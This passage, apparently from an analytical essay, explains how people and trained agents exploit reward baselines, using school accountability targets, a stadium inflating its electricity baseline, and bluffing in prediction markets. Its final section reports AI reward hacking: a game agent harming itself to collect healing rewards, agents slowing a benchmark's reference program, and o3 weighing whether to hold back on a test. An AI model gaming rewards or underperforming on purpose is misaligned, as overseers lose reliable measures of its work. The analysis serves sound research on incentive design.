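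Macartney (2015), in *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability*, used North Carolina's schools as a natural experiment. From the 1996–97 school year, the state paid a bonus to a school's principal and all its teachers if the school's test scores beat a target based on the same pupils' earlier scores. A fifth-grade teacher who does very well therefore raises later targets, which another school has to meet if the teacher's school ends at grade 5, but which the same school has to meet if it runs to grade 8.

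In a simplified version of Macartney's model, the reward for a little more effort in a given grade is proportional to

1 − γ(α − ρ)(1 + γρ + (γρ)² + …)

with one term in the last bracket for each later grade at the same school. Here α is how much next year's target rises for each extra point scored this year, and ρ is how much of that extra point carries over into next year's score. Suppose α = 1 and γ and ρ are both 0.9. In grade 5, the reward for effort is 1 in a school that ends there and 0.78 in a school that runs to grade 8. In grade 4, the figures are 0.91 and 0.73, so the gap between the schools is wider in grade 5.

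If α equals ρ, the target rises exactly as much as the score, and the reason to hold back disappears. A state could therefore remove the ratchet by lowering α, but an easier target may also weaken the incentive to work hard this year.

The data, from 1994 to 2005, fit the prediction. The table shows how many points average scores rose on the state's test scale after the reform, adjusted for differences in pupils, teachers and location.

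| Grade | Schools ending at grade 5 | Schools ending at grade 6 | Schools ending at grade 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.8 | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 5.6 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 8.8 | 5.9 | 7.3 |

Schools that ended at grade 8 almost kept pace in grades 3 and 4 but fell behind by 1.5 points in grade 5. Comparing schools only in grade 5 could mislead, because those ending at grade 8 were mostly rural and may have been changing in other ways. Macartney therefore measured how much more the gap grew in grade 5 than in grade 4, which removes any trend that affected both grades equally. The remaining effect was 4.7% to 5.9% of a standard deviation in scores for schools ending at grade 8, and 3.9% to 5.6% for those ending at grade 6. By comparison, earlier research put the effect of differences between teachers at 8% to 15%.

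Nobody observed teachers holding back, so the evidence is indirect. Some of the effect came from principals moving teachers between grades, although Macartney attributes more than half to effort. Scores rose in every type of school and grade, so the ratchet seems to have reduced the improvement without reversing it, and the bonus may well have done more good than harm.

### Stadium lights before a power cut

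Electricity grid operators sometimes pay customers to use less power in an emergency. To measure the cut, they need a baseline, which is an estimate of what the customer would otherwise have used. The Maryland Stadium Authority, which owns the Camden Yards baseball park in Baltimore, took part in such a programme through a company called Enerwise. One permitted method compared the stadium's power use during an emergency with its use in the hours around it.

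In an invented example, a stadium normally draws 6 megawatts and cuts its use to 2 during an emergency. If it first turns on lights that draw another 1.5 megawatts, the measured cut rises from 4 to 5.5 megawatts, although the grid gets no extra help during the emergency. This baseline manipulation also increases demand just as the grid is running short.

*Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) gives the findings of the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). Stadium staff testified that Enerwise had told them to "turn on everything" they could before an event. Before a one-hour test on August 18, 2009, they switched on the stadium lights, air handlers and other equipment, then turned them off 15 minutes before the test began. They raised power use again before three real emergencies in 2010. Before one of these, witnesses saw the lights come on even though the Orioles,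 the home team, had no game.

The trick brought in no extra money. In the 2009 test, Enerwise's customers in the area would together have exceeded their target even without what the lights and a temporary fix to the stadium's generators added. In 2010, the grid operator noticed the odd pattern and refused to use that baseline, and the stadium met its commitment under another method. Enerwise paid a civil penalty of $780,000 and gave up $20,726 in profits, but those profits came from registering a backup generator that it could not rely on. It accepted the facts without admitting or denying breaking the rules.

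One possible motive was to insure against a penalty. Under new rules in 2009, a company that missed its target in a test would pay 120% of the revenue for the missing amount, and Enerwise and stadium staff had both worried that the generators would fail. The case is good evidence that people will raise a baseline when they can, but it does not show that doing so was profitable.

A paper mill in Rumford received payments because its baseline was inflated. The mill routinely generated some of its own electricity, which looked like a cut in demand when compared with that baseline (FERC, 2020). If the baseline in Baltimore had been measured before the emergency was announced, that day's lighting could not have raised it. A customer could still inflate an earlier baseline if it knew which days would count.

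### Forecasts that reward the latest improvement

A prediction market lets people bet on whether something will happen. In a version designed by the economist Robin Hanson, a sponsor posts a probability and anyone may change it. Once the outcome is known, each trader receives

log(new probability of what happened) − log(old probability of what happened)

The baseline is the forecast in place when the trader arrives. When the payments are added up, the intermediate forecasts cancel out, so the sponsor's total bill depends only on the first and last forecasts. For a yes-or-no question that starts at 0.5, the bill can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms.

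Suppose Alice has evidence that an event is likely. If she moves the probability from 0.5 to 0.8 and the event happens, she earns 0.47. She could also bluff by betting against her own evidence.

| Trade | Change in probability | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Alice bluffs | 0.5 to 0.2 | −0.92 |
| Bob takes the bluff seriously | 0.2 to 0.1 | −0.69 |
| Alice corrects the forecast | 0.1 to 0.8 | 2.08 |
| Total paid by the sponsor | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.47 |

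Alice earns 1.16 and Bob loses 0.69. The bluff changes what each trader gets, but the sponsor still pays 0.47 in total. Alice's extra profit is exactly Bob's loss, as with the glazier who breaks a neighbour's window. If Bob had not traded, her two trades would have earned her 0.47, the same as an honest bet. If he had ignored the bluff and raised the forecast from 0.2 to 0.6, she would have lost 0.63.

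### When bluffing pays

Whether a trader can profit by fooling Bob depends on how the traders' information is related. In *Gaming Prediction Markets*, Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010) study when honest betting is an equilibrium, meaning that no trader can gain by being the only one to change strategy.

In the first case, the truth is already fixed and each trader has a separate clue to it. For example, several customers might each know whether their own copy of a product broke, and bet on whether the factory used poor materials. If we knew the quality of the materials, learning one customer's experience would not help us predict another's. With clues of this kind, honest betting is the only equilibrium.

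In the second case, each trader's information is independent of the others', but together it helps determine the outcome, as votes do in an election. If the number of trades is limited, honest betting is not an equilibrium. If trading can go on forever, no equilibrium reveals all the information after any finite number of trades.

Two invented examples show why. In one, Alice and Bob each run a test of a product that is equally likely to be good or bad, and each test is right 80% of the time. In the other, they are two of five voters who each choose yes or no at random, and each knows only their own vote. Alice trades first and third, and Bob trades second. The last column assumes that Bob believes her bluff. All figures are average profits.

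| What Alice and Bob know | Alice, if both are honest | Bob, if both are honest | Alice, if she bluffs and then corrects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tests of the same product | 0.19 | 0.13 | −0.08 |
| Two of five votes | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The two tests give partly the same information, so whoever trades first takes most of the profit, and Alice has good reason not to waste her turn. The two votes, by contrast, are worth more together than separately, so an honest first trade leaves the larger profit to Bob. Alice does better to mislead him, learn his vote from his trade, and then trade on both votes. If Bob expects this, he will stop believing her, so she can't count on the full 0.14, but honest betting by both still isn't stable.

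Chen and colleagues propose multiplying all payments, gains and losses alike, by a further discount factor after each round. In the first example, Alice's discounted gain from her later correction then has to make up for her early loss, and bluffing beats honesty only if the factor is above 2/3. In the voting example, the threshold is about 0.81. A mild discount factor of 0.99 would therefore prevent neither bluff.

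Their general result covers two traders who take turns and have independent information. The traders may still bluff some of the time, but in any equilibrium the average gap between the market's forecast and the best possible one shrinks exponentially. A simpler remedy is to let each person trade only once, so no one can profit from a bluff in a later trade. However, traders then can't use what they learn from others afterwards.

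These results are theorems about perfectly rational traders, not observations. Chen and colleagues describe the evidence on manipulation in real and experimental prediction markets as mixed, and that evidence comes from ordinary markets, in which people trade with one another.

### What carries over to trained agents

A trained agent needs little foresight to behave like the HFC-23 factories, because the payment for destroying the waste comes soon after the waste is produced. The *Pokémon Red* agent did much the same within a single attempt when it lost health and then collected rewards for healing. An agent could also learn the stadium's trick, which fits into one episode, if training credited the early action with the later payment. SCoRe would have had this problem if its first answer had shared the credit for the second.

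The school case is different because the gain from holding back comes a year later. An agent trained on one year at a time therefore has no reason to hold back, unless it reasons about the consequences of its scores, as o3 did in the chemistry test.

In the school example, the ratchet cut the reward for extra effort from 1 to 0.78. Teachers find effort tiring, so a smaller reward leads them to do less. An agent that doesn't find effort tiring, and isn't penalized for it, would still do its best, because 0.78 is more than zero. It would hold back only if a better result now lowered its total reward, as happened when a single first score set the baseline for ten later attempts. Designers can make an agent do less, as teachers do, if they penalize time or computation, and many already subtract a small penalty for each step.

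People can also find ways to earn more by reading the rules. One HFC-23 factory kept its waste share below the limit in its first monitoring period and above it in every later one, perhaps because its managers had worked out how the limit affected their income. An agent that learns by trial and error has to stumble on such an opportunity before training can reinforce it, but a language model that can see how its reward works may not need to. In the benchmark experiment by Zhong and colleagues, only agents that could read the scoring code slowed the reference program.

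Alice's bluff works only if it fools Bob. If Bob is also a learning agent, each loss makes him less likely to follow her, so a bluff that works early in training may stop working later. This protection is weaker if Bob is a fixed program or a person who trades only once.

Other restraints on people don't automatically apply to trained agents. Enerwise faced witnesses, a suspicious grid operator and a fine many times larger than the profits it had to give up. A fine affects a trained agent only if it enters the reward or the agent has some other reason to avoid it. But the designer of a trained agent can avoid the problem that Calel described, where a regulator has to decide whether to pay after a factory is already running. The designer can set the reward formula before training starts and let a program apply it.
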